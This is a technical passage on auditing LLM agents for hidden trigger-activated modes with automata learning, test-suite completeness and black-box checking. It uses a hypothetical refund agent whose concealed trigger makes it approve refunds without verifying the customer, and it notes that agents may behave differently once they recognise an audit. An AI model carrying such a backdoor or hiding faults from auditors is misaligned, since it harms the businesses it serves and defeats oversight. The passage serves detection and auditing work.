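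When Vaandrager and colleagues compared the algorithms on protocol and bank card models, a version of L# that chooses each input after seeing the previous output was among the fastest on every model. But the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared once they also counted the testing needed to find counterexamples. The tree of all answers can also become too large. They estimated that the tree for a controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs would need about 25 million positions.

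An audit of an LLM agent is unlikely to reach that size, because the queries would become too expensive long before the computer ran out of memory. L# therefore seems a reasonable default, and its tree lets the auditor look up the conversations behind every state. TTT may be better if the counterexamples come from long recorded conversations.

### Starting from an earlier model

Companies often update their agents, and an auditor who has learned a state machine of one version can reuse it to learn the next. In adaptive learning, the learner receives one or more reference models, such as a machine learned from an earlier version. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) extends L# to adaptive learning with two techniques.

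The first is rebuilding, in which the learner tries sequences on the new system that reach and separate states in the old model. If the old model is the four-state machine of the refund agent, the learner sends *sssr* and *ssr* early on. If the new version has the same trigger, the learner finds U1 and U2 without waiting for a counterexample.

The second technique, state matching, helps when the update has changed how the system reaches its states. For example, the new refund agent might first ask customers to accept its terms. The learner compares the answers from each known state with the old model's predictions for each old state. When a known state and an old state agree on all or most inputs, the learner reuses the old model's separating sequences from the known state.

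Kruger, Junges and Rot report that their method can reduce the number of inputs by up to two orders of magnitude. They tested it on conventional state machines, so the reduction for LLM agents is unknown. An old model also directs the learner only to old triggers. If an update raised the number of status requests from three to five, *sssr* would end in a refusal, and the learner could again stop at a two-state model.

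An auditor could also hand-write a reference model that contains a suspected trigger. The learner would then try the sequences needed to confirm it. A wrong guess would waste some queries but could not add a false state, because L# adds a new state only after the real agent gives different answers.

### Using an LLM as the learner

An LLM could, in principle, choose the queries and build the hypotheses itself. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 randomly generated automata that only accept or reject a sequence, each with two input symbols and 2 to 9 states. Each LLM had one tool for asking whether the automaton accepts a given sequence and another for proposing a complete automaton. If the proposal was wrong, the second tool returned a short counterexample. The LLM could make up to twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed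 for the same automaton.

L* and TTT solved all 80 automata. None of the six LLMs solved more than 25% of the automata with 8 or 9 states. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of those with 4 or 5 states, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 15%. The three models that ran without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-5.4, solved none with 4 or more states. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did solve the largest automata, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

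To find out why runs failed, Menaged and colleagues gave the answers from each failed run to standard programs that build automata from recorded data. If one of these programs found the right automaton, the LLM had collected enough information but had drawn the wrong conclusion. Otherwise, it had asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways. They also wasted more queries as the runs grew longer. After about 60 steps, around 20% of the queries from even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were repeated questions or hypotheses that earlier answers had contradicted.

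Gemini 3.1 Pro also relied too much on equivalence queries. In 92.5% of cases, it made more of them than the automaton had states, which the classic algorithms never do. In an audit, this would add a lot of work, because each equivalence query means a whole round of testing.

These scores probably understate what LLMs can do now, because stronger models have appeared since the study. The set-up also put the LLMs at a disadvantage, because they could not run code and the researchers removed their reasoning after each step, leaving only the earlier queries, answers and hypotheses. An LLM that can run code could use an existing implementation of L# or TTT.

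The auditor has little reason to give this part of the work to an LLM, even a better one, because a small program does it without mistakes and with almost no compute. An LLM is more likely to help with the part that L# leaves open, by reading the agent's instructions and suggesting sequences that might be triggers. The auditor can check each suggestion with a few output queries, so a bad suggestion wastes only those queries.

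## Searching for counterexamples

L# found the refund agent's hidden path only because the teacher supplied *sssr*. With a real agent, the auditor has to search for counterexamples instead. If the search finds none, the auditor accepts the hypothesis, which may still be wrong if the tests missed a difference between it and the agent. The choice of tests therefore largely determines whether an audit finds a hidden mode.

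### Random sampling

The simplest search draws test sequences at random. Angluin worked out how many tests this takes. The auditor chooses a distribution to draw from and two numbers. The error ε is the largest tolerable probability that a random test would expose a difference between the agent and the hypothesis. The other number, δ, is the acceptable risk of ending up with a hypothesis whose error is larger than ε. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the number of tests for the *i*-th hypothesis as

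*q*ᵢ = ⌈(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* · ln 2)⌉

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 369 tests for the first hypothesis, 439 for the second and 508 for the third.

If a hypothesis has an error of at least ε, a random test misses the difference with probability at most 1 − ε, and *q* independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^*q*. With the formula's number of tests, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. The risks for successive hypotheses are therefore at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to no more than δ. Later hypotheses need more tests because each one gives the auditor another chance to accept a wrong machine.

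On the refund agent, a uniformly random test of four inputs has a 1 in 81 chance of being the trigger, *sssr*. The chance of missing it in *n* tests is (80/81)ⁿ, so an auditor needs 242 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. If the agent approves the refund in only one in ten runs after the trigger, the auditor needs about 2,400 tests for the same chance of seeing an approval.

### Why a rare trigger can slip through

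The guarantee allows the final hypothesis to be wrong, as long as it is rarely wrong on the chosen distribution. Suppose the auditor of the refund agent sets both ε and δ to 5%. The two-state machine is the second hypothesis, so the formula requires 88 tests. There is a 34% chance that none of them is *sssr*, in which case the auditor accepts the two-state machine, which lacks the hidden path. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the machine's error is 1.2%, below the permitted 5%.

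Angluin gives a more extreme example, in which the task is to identify one secret string of *n* binary digits. Identifying it exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, while the number of random samples needed grows only in proportion to *n*. But the sampling method may name the wrong string, and its answer still counts as approximately correct if both strings are rare enough in the distribution. A hidden trigger is much like the secret string, so a method can meet this standard and still miss the trigger the auditor is looking for.

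The auditor could draw the tests from real customers' conversations. The error ε would then be the share of conversations that the model gets wrong. This measure suits accidental faults, whose harm is proportional to how often they occur, but an attacker sends the trigger on purpose. If the trigger appears by chance in one conversation in a million, the auditor has to set ε to one in a million, and the formula requires about 3.7 million tests for the first hypothesis alone.

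The loop may also never end. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) notes that a learner that relies on sampling may run forever if no finite state machine describes the system, and therefore limits the number of rounds. An agent that remembers everything a user has said could cause the same problem, so the auditor needs a similar limit.

### Choosing a better distribution

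Longer tests are one improvement. A random sequence of ten inputs has a 3.4% chance of exposing the refund agent's trigger, so 86 tests give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. With even longer tests, the chance per test levels off at about 3.6%, because a random customer soon proves their identity, and after that the agent and the two-state hypothesis behave identically.

Another method, from *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016), builds each test from three parts. The first is the stored sequence that leads to a randomly chosen known state. The second is a series of random inputs, at least three and eleven on average. The third is a sequence that separates the state predicted by the hypothesis from other states. This last part matters because a test may reach a hidden state without producing any unusual output. After *sss*,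 for example, the refund agent has switched to V, but only a refund request shows it.

Starting from known states is most useful when a trigger works only late in a conversation. If an agent has three input symbols and reaching a state takes one particular sequence of five inputs, a random test from the beginning will open with that sequence only once in 243 attempts on average, while a test that starts with the stored sequence will always reach the state.

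Some triggers count events, so the auditor can also favour tests that repeat inputs. The table compares three ways of drawing tests for two versions of the refund agent, one triggered by three status requests and the other by ten. The tests have four and eleven inputs respectively, just enough to reveal each trigger, not counting the stored sequence at the start of each test in the second row. In the last row, each input repeats the previous one with probability 70% and is otherwise chosen at random from all three symbols.

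| How the auditor draws tests | Tests for a 95% chance, trigger of three | Tests for a 95% chance, trigger of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally likely | 242 | about 531,000 |
| Known state, random inputs, then *r* | 161 | about 354,000 |
| Frequent repetition | 139 | 669 |

Repetition makes the longer trigger practical to find, but it makes other triggers harder to find. If a trigger test has four inputs and each differs from the one before, repetition lowers the chance of generating that test from 1 in 81 to 1 in 3,000. Since the auditor doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect, it is safer to divide the tests among several distributions.

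A computer can also choose tests without sending anything to the agent. It makes altered copies of the hypothesis, each with one extra state that the learner might have overlooked, and selects tests on which a copy and the hypothesis give different outputs. For the refund agent, one copy could have a separate state after *s*, from which *ssr* ends in an approval. The test *sssr* would reveal that state. But there are 27 possible endings of three inputs, and each further input triples that number.

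### Mutating tests with a fuzzer

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of unusual inputs. Mutation-based fuzzers create these inputs by making small changes to existing tests. Smetsers and colleagues used AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a mutation-based fuzzer that also measures which parts of the program's code each test runs. If a changed test reaches new code, AFL keeps it and makes further changes to it. AFL can also splice two tests together. The search can therefore approach a complicated trigger in steps, as long as each step runs some new code.

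The researchers compared the fuzzer AFL with a learner on programs from a 2016 software verification competition. The learner used the three-part tests described above to find counterexamples. In nine programs with numbered error states, the two methods together found 273 of these states. The fuzzer found 271 and the learner 252, and each found some that the other missed. The fuzzer ran for about ten days and the learner for up to about a week.

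In further experiments on programs from the 2015 competition, Smetsers and colleagues gave the fuzzer's tests to the learner as possible counterexamples. On one program, a learner with systematic tests found 25 states and 19 of the 29 errors. Increasing the search depth from one to eight raised the number of queries to 246 million but revealed no more states or errors. With the fuzzer's tests, the learner found 334 states and all 29 errors in 16,731 queries. This count excludes the day the fuzzer spent producing the tests, but the result shows that a deeper search helps little if it tries the wrong inputs.

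An auditor probably couldn't repeat this success on an LLM agent. AFL needs to observe the running code, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Even with full access, the auditor would learn little about the LLM itself from code coverage, because the model runs essentially the same calculations whether or not the text contains a trigger. Coverage could still help with the agent's tools, which are ordinary programs.

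For the rest of the agent, the auditor could keep tests that cause new behaviour, such as an unfamiliar order of tool calls or a new kind of note in memory. This would help find triggers that leave traces along the way, as in the shopping agents that took a step back when a cue was missing. The refund agent leaves no such trace before the approval.

Another obstacle is that agents are slow to test. AFL can run about 10,000 tests per second on one processor core, and it ran more than two billion on some of the competition programs. If a test of an agent takes ten seconds, 86,400 tests can be run on one copy of the agent in ten days.

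### Tests from logs and language models

Recorded conversations provide tests that need few new queries, because they already contain the agent's answers. The auditor translates them into symbols and checks whether the hypothesis predicts the recorded outputs. The auditor then reruns only the mismatches on the agent, to rule out differences in memory or tools. Kruger and colleagues mention an earlier project on industrial control software that tried recorded runs before starting more demanding tests. Logs can reveal a hidden mode only if somebody has already triggered it, but a customer may have done so by accident.

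An LLM can propose sequences that random sampling would rarely produce, such as one in which a customer claims to be staff and then asks about an old order. There is little evidence that this speeds up learning. Kruger and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read the TLS standard and write small models of which message sequences should be free of errors. A learner that used these models usually needed about as many inputs as one without them. The researchers suggest that the TLS implementations may have been too easy to learn or the models too general. They also weren't looking for triggers, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether an LLM can help find them.

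### Black-box checking

The searches described so far look for any difference between the agent and the hypothesis. An auditor usually cares most about a few forbidden actions, and can use rules about them to direct the search. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed this method, called black-box checking, in 1999. It uses a model checker, a program that determines whether any path through a state machine breaks a given rule.

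For the refund agent, the rule could be "no approval before the customer has proved their identity". The auditor writes it as a machine with two states, "not proved" and "proved". The output "verified" moves the machine to "proved", and the output "approved" is forbidden in "not proved". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to build such rules from similar facts about an agent, such as whether a user is authenticated or a budget is exceeded.

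The model checker runs the hypothesis and the rule side by side and lists every pair of states they can reach together. In the two-state hypothesis, the start state is always paired with "not proved" and V with "proved", so the rule holds. In the correct four-state machine, the inputs *sss* lead to V while the rule is still in "not proved". A refund request then gets an approval that the rule forbids, so the checker reports *sssr*. The check uses very little computing time and sends no messages to the agent.

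The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis from output queries.
2. The model checker looks for a path in the hypothesis that breaks a rule.
3. If it finds one, the adapter runs that input sequence on the real agent. If the agent behaves as predicted, it has broken the rule. Otherwise, the prediction was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence as a counterexample.
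4. If the model checker finds no such path, the auditor searches for a counterexample by testing.

Step 3 is useful whether or not the prediction is right, since a single query produces either a violation or a counterexample.

Black-box checking would not have found the refund agent's trigger by itself. The single-state and two-state hypotheses both obey the rule, so the auditor still has to find *sssr* by testing. The method helps when the learner already has part of the evidence. Suppose a different version of the agent adds the delivery address to its status reply once a customer is verified, and the learner uses this to distinguish state V from the start state. The alphabet also has an input *m*, in which the customer says a colleague has already checked their identity.

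The learner sends *ms*, and the reply includes the address, so it infers that *m* leads to V. It has never sent a refund request after *m*, but the hypothesis now predicts that the agent would approve one. The model checker reports *mr* as a violation, and one query shows whether the agent really pays. Without the rule, the auditor would have to find *mr* by chance.

In *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) find more counterexamples before testing begins by also checking a stricter rule. When a hypothesis obeys the original rule, the model checker checks it against the stricter one. For the refund agent, the stricter rule might require proof of identity in the message immediately before an approval. The two-state hypothesis predicts that *vsr* breaks this rule, so the adapter runs *vsr* on the agent. A refusal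 would be a counterexample, but the agent approves, as intended, and the auditor goes on to testing. On a model of a car's automatic transmission, this method was up to 66% faster than ordinary black-box checking.

### How well black-box checking finds violations

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic evaluation of the method. It used 77 state machines that earlier researchers had learned from real systems: 47 from implementations of Bluetooth, SSH and DTLS (a relative of TLS), and 30 from industrial controllers. The machines broke their rules in 310 known cases. Pellen and colleagues ran every experiment with 50 random seeds because the tests in step 4 were partly random.

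They also added a monitor that checks every answer against the rules as it arrives, including answers to the learner's own queries. On the refund agent, the monitor would report the violation as soon as any test happened to be *sssr*, before the learner had worked out the four states. For the violations in the study, the monitor cut the number of queries by 21% on average.

Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations in at least one of the 50 runs. An auditor would normally do only one run, and a single run found 278 on average, or 90%. The six violations that no run found were all in controllers too large to explore within the researchers' limit.

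Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with learning the complete machine first and checking the rules only at the end. Complete learning succeeded on 32 of the machines with violations, which contained 118 of the violations. To find those violations, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that complete learning used, and never more than 53%. It could stop early because a rough hypothesis was often enough. The hypotheses had 17 states on average when a violation was found, while the real machines had 210. For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses of about 14 states were enough to expose five violations.

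Black-box checking saves few queries when there is no violation to find. On machines that obeyed at least one of their rules, it took on average 92% of the queries of complete learning to finish, and on some machines it took more. An auditor of a well-behaved agent should therefore not expect to finish with only 3% of the queries.

Pellen and colleagues also tried ordinary model-based testing, which derives tests from the rules without learning a state machine. They allowed it ten tests for every query black-box checking had needed. It found 32 of 48 violations, but only 17 of those with every random seed. Black-box checking found all 48 every time, though the researchers had chosen these 48 because it found them with few queries.

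For the 32 violations that both methods found, black-box checking used 1,212 inputs on average, compared with 127,137 for model-based testing. Its advantage in the number of tests was less clear, because the tests in model-based testing were much longer. For some violations, model-based testing needed fewer tests than black-box checking. The number of inputs matters more for an agent, since the LLM has to answer every message.

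It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to LLM agents. The researchers ran computer simulations of the learned machines, so every answer was deterministic, instant and correctly labelled. They estimate that the same experiments on real implementations would have taken decades. A program generated the rules for the controllers, which account for 182 of the 310 violations, so real audit rules might be easier or harder to check.

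The simulations also left out the final search, because each experiment ended once the hypothesis matched the known machine. A real auditor doesn't know when the hypothesis is correct and has to keep testing. In an earlier study of a real SSH server, learning took two days, about half of which was spent testing the final hypothesis.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) brings the idea closer to LLMs by combining learning with rule checks on recurrent networks, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. But an agent with tools, memory and variable answers is much harder to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that when an agent's behaviour is random, a checker has to estimate how likely a violation is.

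### Cutting tests short after an error

Many tests waste inputs on a system that has already stopped responding. De Ruiter and Poll avoided most of their tests on one TLS server by never continuing after it closed the connection. Kruger and colleagues extend this idea to any system in which every output after an error is also an error. They end each test at the first error and prove that the shorter tests detect the same differences between such systems. If the auditor also knows in advance which sequences lead to errors, the tests can stop just before the errors occur.

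The reduction in inputs and resets ranged from about a factor of ten to several orders of magnitude, depending on how much information the learner was given. For an industrial controller with 115 states, a learner given the exact set of sequences that cause errors needed about 8,400 inputs and resets. A learner given only the fact that errors are permanent had found 73 states when it reached the limit of a million inputs and resets, and an ordinary learner had found 27.

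The method is risky if the assumption is wrong. When Kruger and colleagues gave the learner faulty information about which sequences led to errors, it usually produced an incorrect machine, and one version of the algorithm never reported a problem.

An agent's refusal is usually not a permanent error, because the customer can write again. If the auditor ended every test at the first refusal, the search would miss an agent that gives in after three refused requests, like the Wi-Fi router that accepted a weaker cipher after three failed handshakes. It is safer to end a test only when the conversation is over, for example because the agent has closed the chat. If the alphabet includes a symbol for starting a new session that keeps the memory, tests need to continue even after that point.

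### The order of the search and when to stop

None of these studies compared the searches on LLM agents, so the following order is a judgement based mainly on cost. The auditor should check the rules on every answer from the start, which requires no extra queries. For each new hypothesis, the search could then proceed as follows:

1. Compare the hypothesis with recorded conversations, if there are any.
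2. Run the model checker and try every predicted violation on the agent.
3. Try suspected triggers, including those an LLM has proposed.
4. Run random tests from known states, some with many repetitions, and mutate any that cause unusual behaviour.
5. Draw independent tests from a fixed distribution, with the number given by Angluin's formula.
6. If the budget allows, run a systematic test suite, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

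When the auditor finds a counterexample, the learner builds a new hypothesis and the auditor returns to step 1. Only the independent tests in step 5 count towards the sampling guarantee, because the formula assumes that the auditor doesn't adjust the distribution based on earlier results.

Kruger and colleagues describe a program that divides its effort between different sets of tests. It scores each set by how often that set has produced a counterexample and favours the more successful sets, but sometimes picks one at random. In an audit, the program should pick at random fairly often, because early counterexamples mostly concern ordinary behaviour, and the tests that find them may be poor at finding a hidden mode.

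The auditor should choose a stopping rule before the search begins. An auditor who decides during the search may stop as soon as the results look clean or continue until something suspicious turns up, and either makes the outcome hard to interpret. The rule could set the test distribution, ε and δ, a maximum number of rounds and a total budget. For example, with ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the auditor would accept the third hypothesis only after 5,076 random tests without a mismatch.

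If the budget runs out first, the auditor can still run the model checker on the last hypothesis and try the violations it predicts, as Pellen and colleagues did when they reached their limit. The audit report should then say that the search was incomplete and whether the learner was still finding new states. In eight of the programs that Smetsers and colleagues studied, new states were still appearing every ten minutes after a week, when a server restart ended the experiment.

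## What a passed test suite guarantees

No finite test suite can by itself prove a hypothesis correct, because the agent could behave as predicted until the end of the longest test and then deviate on the next input. Peleska calls this the time-bomb problem in a tutorial on model-based testing.

A guarantee needs an assumption about which machines the agent could be. Testers call this set of machines a fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in it that behaves differently from the hypothesis fails at least one test. If the agent belongs to the fault domain and passes a complete suite, the hypothesis is correct for every possible input sequence, including untested ones. Random sampling can only show that differences are probably rare.

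Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* lists the usual assumptions, including that the system doesn't change during the tests, that it has the same input alphabet as the model, and that its number of states has an upper limit. The methods below also assume a reset that always works.

### The W-method

The classic complete suite comes from the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. It assumes that the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the suite as

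*T* = *P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*

Here *P* is a state cover, so its sequences reach every state of the hypothesis. The middle part contains all sequences of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and *W* contains enough separating sequences to tell any two states of the hypothesis apart. Each test joins one sequence from each part:

1. It goes to a known state.
2. It adds up to *k* arbitrary inputs, to reach states that the hypothesis may lack.
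3. It tries one more input.
4. It applies a separating sequence, to check that the agent is now in the state the hypothesis predicts.

For the two-state hypothesis of the refund agent, *P* contains the empty sequence, which stays at the start, and *v*, which leads to V. *W* contains only *r*. With *k* = 1, the auditor tries all nine sequences of two inputs from each state and ends each test with a refund request, which makes 18 tests. Shorter sequences need no separate tests because they are the beginnings of longer ones. The agent passes all 18 tests. The test closest to the trigger is *ssr*, which ends in a refusal, as the hypothesis predicts.

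With *k* = 2, there are 27 sequences of three inputs and 54 tests. The tests include *sssr*, which the agent fails. The real agent has two more states than the hypothesis, so it lies outside the fault domain for *k* = 1 and inside the one for *k* = 2. Some tests are the beginnings of others, so the auditor has to run only 15 of the 18 tests for *k* = 1 and 45 of the 54 for *k* = 2.

The proof first shows that the suite reaches every state of the agent, then that it checks every arrow between them. If the agent passes, the sequences in *P* lead to as many different states as the hypothesis has, because the separating sequences distinguish them. At most *k* other states remain. The shortest route to any of them from the states already reached passes only through other unknown states, so it takes at most *k* inputs, and the suite reaches them all. With one further input, the suite follows every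 arrow out of every state, and it uses the separating sequences to check where each arrow leads.

This guarantee requires a test suite whose size grows with the alphabet size to the power *k* + 1. A hypothesis with 10 states and an alphabet of 20 symbols needs at least 10 · 20⁴ = 1.6 million tests for *k* = 3, even if *W* contains only one sequence. Allowing one more extra state multiplies this number by 20.

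A small *k* is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. An agent that saves a single note, such as "this customer has complained before", could have 20 states where the hypothesis has 10. The W-method would need about two quadrillion tests to cover the ten extra states.

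### Combination locks

Edward Moore showed with an example that tests of a black box can't avoid this growth in the worst case. His machine works like a combination lock that opens only after one particular sequence of inputs and goes back to the start after any wrong input. A lock with *n* states and *d* inputs has *d*^(*n*−1) combinations to try, according to Yannakakis in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*. A lock hidden behind a correct part of the system multiplies the number of tests for that part by *d*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of extra states.

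Choosing tests more cleverly doesn't help, because a failed attempt rules out only the combination it tried. A long test can try several combinations in a row, but each input completes at most one. With three symbols and a combination of ten inputs, ruling out every combination takes at least 59,049 inputs. A tester who tries them in random order will go through about half on average before finding the right one. An LLM could suggest likely combinations, for example from the agent's instructions, but the tester would still have to try all the others to rule out a lock.

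The refund agent's trigger is a short combination lock. The table shows how many tests the W-method needs to find longer versions, starting from the two-state hypothesis. The counts apply when one separating sequence is enough and the trigger leads to V. If the trigger led to a state that the hypothesis lacks, *k* would have to be one higher for the guarantee to hold.

| Inputs in the trigger | Extra states (*k*) | Tests with 3 symbols | Tests with 20 symbols |
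|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 54 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 486 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 9 | 118,098 | 20 trillion |
| 20 | 19 | 7 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ |

A tester can avoid needing this many tests only with information that inputs and outputs don't provide. Lee and Yannakakis discuss status messages, which report a machine's current state. A status message would reveal each correct step towards opening the lock, so the tester could find the combination one input at a time. For ten inputs and three symbols, this would take at most 30 attempts. StateInspector has a similar advantage because it reads a program's memory. An auditor could also track the state of an agent that counts status requests in a note the auditor can read, but not if the count exists only inside the LLM's calculations.

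### Suites for particular kinds of trigger

De Ruiter and Poll give the example of a backdoor that opens after 100 copies of one message. Finding it looks infeasible by this arithmetic, because with their alphabet of eight symbols the W-method would need on the order of 8¹⁰⁰ tests, a number with 91 digits.

But eight tests are enough to find this backdoor. In each, the tester sends one of the eight symbols 100 times and then a separating sequence. If the backdoor might work only from a later point in the protocol, the tester can repeat the eight tests from every known state, 72 in total for a server with nine states. The same method finds the ten-request version of the refund agent's trigger in six tests instead of 118,098.

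The eight tests are complete for a much narrower fault domain, in which any extra states lie along repetitions of a single symbol. They would miss a backdoor that opens after two messages have alternated 50 times. Repeating every pattern of up to three symbols would also find that backdoor, and takes 568 tests from the start state. These tests would still miss a trigger made of 50 copies of one message followed by 50 of another. The number of tests thus depends more on how many triggers of a given length the auditor wants to rule out than on the length itself.

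*Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that faults involving extra states may need long tests to find, and that resets divide testing into shorter sequences that may be less likely to find them. An auditor with a fixed number of messages should therefore save some for a few very long conversations.

Kruger, Junges and Rot also make suites smaller by making assumptions about the system's structure. One assumption is that inputs which seem to have no effect anywhere in the hypothesis aren't needed to reach new states. Their example is the tea button on a coffee machine that never dispenses tea. For one hypothesis with *k* = 2, leaving two apparently useless inputs out of the middle part of the tests reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. Other versions leave out inputs that matter only in an earlier phase, such as logging in, or combine only inputs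 that the system tends to use together.

These smaller suites worked well on industrial controllers. The researchers mixed them with standard tests and limited the learner to 100 million inputs and resets for each of 23 models. It learned 12 in at least 80% of runs, compared with three when it used standard tests alone. The gains on small and medium-sized models were limited.

However, the assumption about useless inputs is a poor one for hidden modes, because an input that seems to do nothing is a natural place to hide a trigger. In the two-state hypothesis of the refund agent, *r* and *s* never change the state, and *v* leads to V, which no input leaves. None of the three inputs is active by Kruger and colleagues' definition, so their suite shrinks to the 18 tests that miss the trigger and stays at 18 however large *k* is.

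The researchers mix the suites because nobody can check such an assumption on a black box. A false assumption may also go unnoticed, as happened when Kruger and colleagues gave a learner faulty information about which sequences led to errors.

### Limiting the distance instead of the number of states

In 1964, Frederick Hennie asked for practical tests that would still work if a fault added many states. Vaandrager and Melse answer him with a fault domain that limits how far away the extra states are, rather than how many there are. Their main assumption is that every state of the system can be reached by a sequence from a set *A*, followed by at most *k* inputs. *A* is typically the state cover of the hypothesis.

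With *n* sequences in *A* and *l* input symbols, such a system can have up to

*n* + (1 + *l* + *l*² + … + *l*^(*k*−1)) · (*nl* − *n* + 1)

states. The formula counts every new state that one input can lead to from the known ones, then every state one input further on, and so on. For a learned model of a TCP server (TCP is the protocol that delivers data reliably over the internet) with 55 states and 13 inputs, *k* = 2 allows up to 9,309 states. The older assumption, with the same *k*, allows 57.

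Vaandrager and Melse call a suite *k*-*A*-complete if it detects every faulty machine in this domain and every machine in which two sequences from *A* lead to equivalent states. Detecting the second group needs no extra tests, since the suite already checks that the known states differ. Under the usual conditions, a *k*-*A*-complete suite also detects every faulty machine with up to *k* extra states. This older property is called *m*-completeness, where *m* is the largest number of states the system may have.

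The W-method is *k*-*A*-complete, so the stronger guarantee requires no extra tests. The 54 tests for the refund agent's two-state hypothesis cover machines with up to 22 states instead of four, provided that every state is within two inputs of the start or V.

This helps most with the kind of agent for which a small *k* seemed unrealistic. Suppose again that the hypothesis has 10 states and the agent can save a note about a complaint. If the customer can complain at any time, and the complaint changes nothing else, each of the ten new states is one input away from a known state. The agent is therefore in the new fault domain with *k* = 1. Testing for that domain takes 4,000 tests with 20 input symbols and one separating sequence, whereas the auditor would have needed two quadrillion tests if *k* had limited the number of extra states.

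The new fault domain includes machines with many extra states near the known ones, but a deep combination lock, which needs a long input sequence to trigger, is as hard to find as before. If the refund agent's trigger is ten status requests, the last of its nine extra states is nine inputs from the start, so *k* has to be 9 under either assumption.

Vaandrager and Melse prove *k*-*A*-completeness for two families of tests, HSI and Wp, which includes the W-method as a special case. Both families can save tests by applying only the separating sequences needed for the state the hypothesis predicts, though Wp still applies all of them at some points. In the refund agent's four-state machine, for example, *r* alone confirms V, while the W-method would also apply *sr* and *ssr*.

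Three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, are *m*-complete but not always *k*-*A*-complete. The counterexample for SPYH is a turnstile that unlocks when somebody inserts a coin (*c*) and then lets one person push through (*p*). A published SPYH suite for this two-state machine has five tests and detects every fault in machines with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse built a faulty machine that passes all five tests, although its five states are all within one input of the two known states. The sequence *cpcp* exposes the fault, and it is one of the six tests that the W-method with *k* = 1 would need. For an auditor looking for hidden modes, W, Wp or HSI is a better choice, despite needing a few more tests.

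Nobody yet knows how many real faults lie in the new fault domain for a small *k*. Vaandrager and Melse mention encouraging experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who planted faults in models of an airbag controller and a train's speed monitor. Suites from the W and Wp methods were much better at finding faults than random tests, even when the faults were outside the fault domain. But the planted faults imitated programming mistakes, so the result may not hold for deliberately hidden triggers.

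### What variable answers do to the guarantee

All these proofs assume a deterministic machine, for which one run of each test is enough. But an agent may fail a test in some runs and pass it in others. Yannakakis treats testing as a game between the tester and the system. If the system chooses at random and has a reliable reset, the probability of seeing a fault approaches one as the tester repeats each sequence.

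As before, 29 independent runs of a test have a 95% chance of exposing a mode that appears in one run in ten. A complete suite contains at least one revealing test for every faulty machine in its fault domain, so running the whole suite 29 times gives the same 95% chance. The 45 tests on the two-state hypothesis therefore require 1,305 runs. If the mode appears in only one run in 100, the auditor needs 299 runs of each test.

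These figures don't apply if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the audit. In Yannakakis's terms, the system is then an opponent that tries to hide its faults, and repeating the tests may never reveal them.

More complicated models also need new proofs. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that, for some classes of system, W, Wp and HSI suites can miss faults if they use ordinary separating sequences, but are complete if they use a stricter kind. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method and a fault domain like Vaandrager and Melse's to a broader class of automata. An auditor who models an agent's random choices explicitly therefore has to check which proof, if any, covers that model.

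### What the adapter does to the guarantee

A complete suite covers every sequence of abstract symbols, but the agent receives real messages. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) deals with a similar gap in systems whose inputs contain data. The tester picks a finite set of concrete inputs and runs a complete suite over them. If the system passes, it agrees with the model on all sequences of those inputs. Extending this guarantee to other inputs requires further assumptions.

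For an agent, the guarantee also assumes that every wording of a symbol has the same effect. Suppose five of the adapter's 20 wordings for *s* contain the word "parcel", and we test the version of the refund agent that counts only status requests with that word. If the adapter chooses wordings at random, a single run of *sssr* has a 1 in 64 chance of using "parcel" in all three status requests. The suite with *k* = 2 includes the abstract test needed to expose the hidden mode, but the agent will probably pass it.

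Misread replies can also make a failed test look passed, or cause more false alarms than anyone can check. In 1.6 million tests with five replies each, misreading 1% of replies would put at least one wrong label in almost 80,000 tests.

An adapter can also hide a flaw by following the protocol too faithfully. OpenSSL 1.0.1g accepted a ChangeCipherSpec message before the client and server had exchanged any key material. It then computed its keys from public data alone, which allowed an attacker to take over the session. The state machine that de Ruiter and Poll learned showed that the server accepted the early message. It showed no data exchange afterwards, because the adapter had computed its own keys in the normal way and couldn't decrypt the replies. With a simple change, the adapter could have carried out the attack. Checking the learned machine only for a second path to application data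 would have missed the flaw, and a larger *k* would not have helped.

### What an audit report can say

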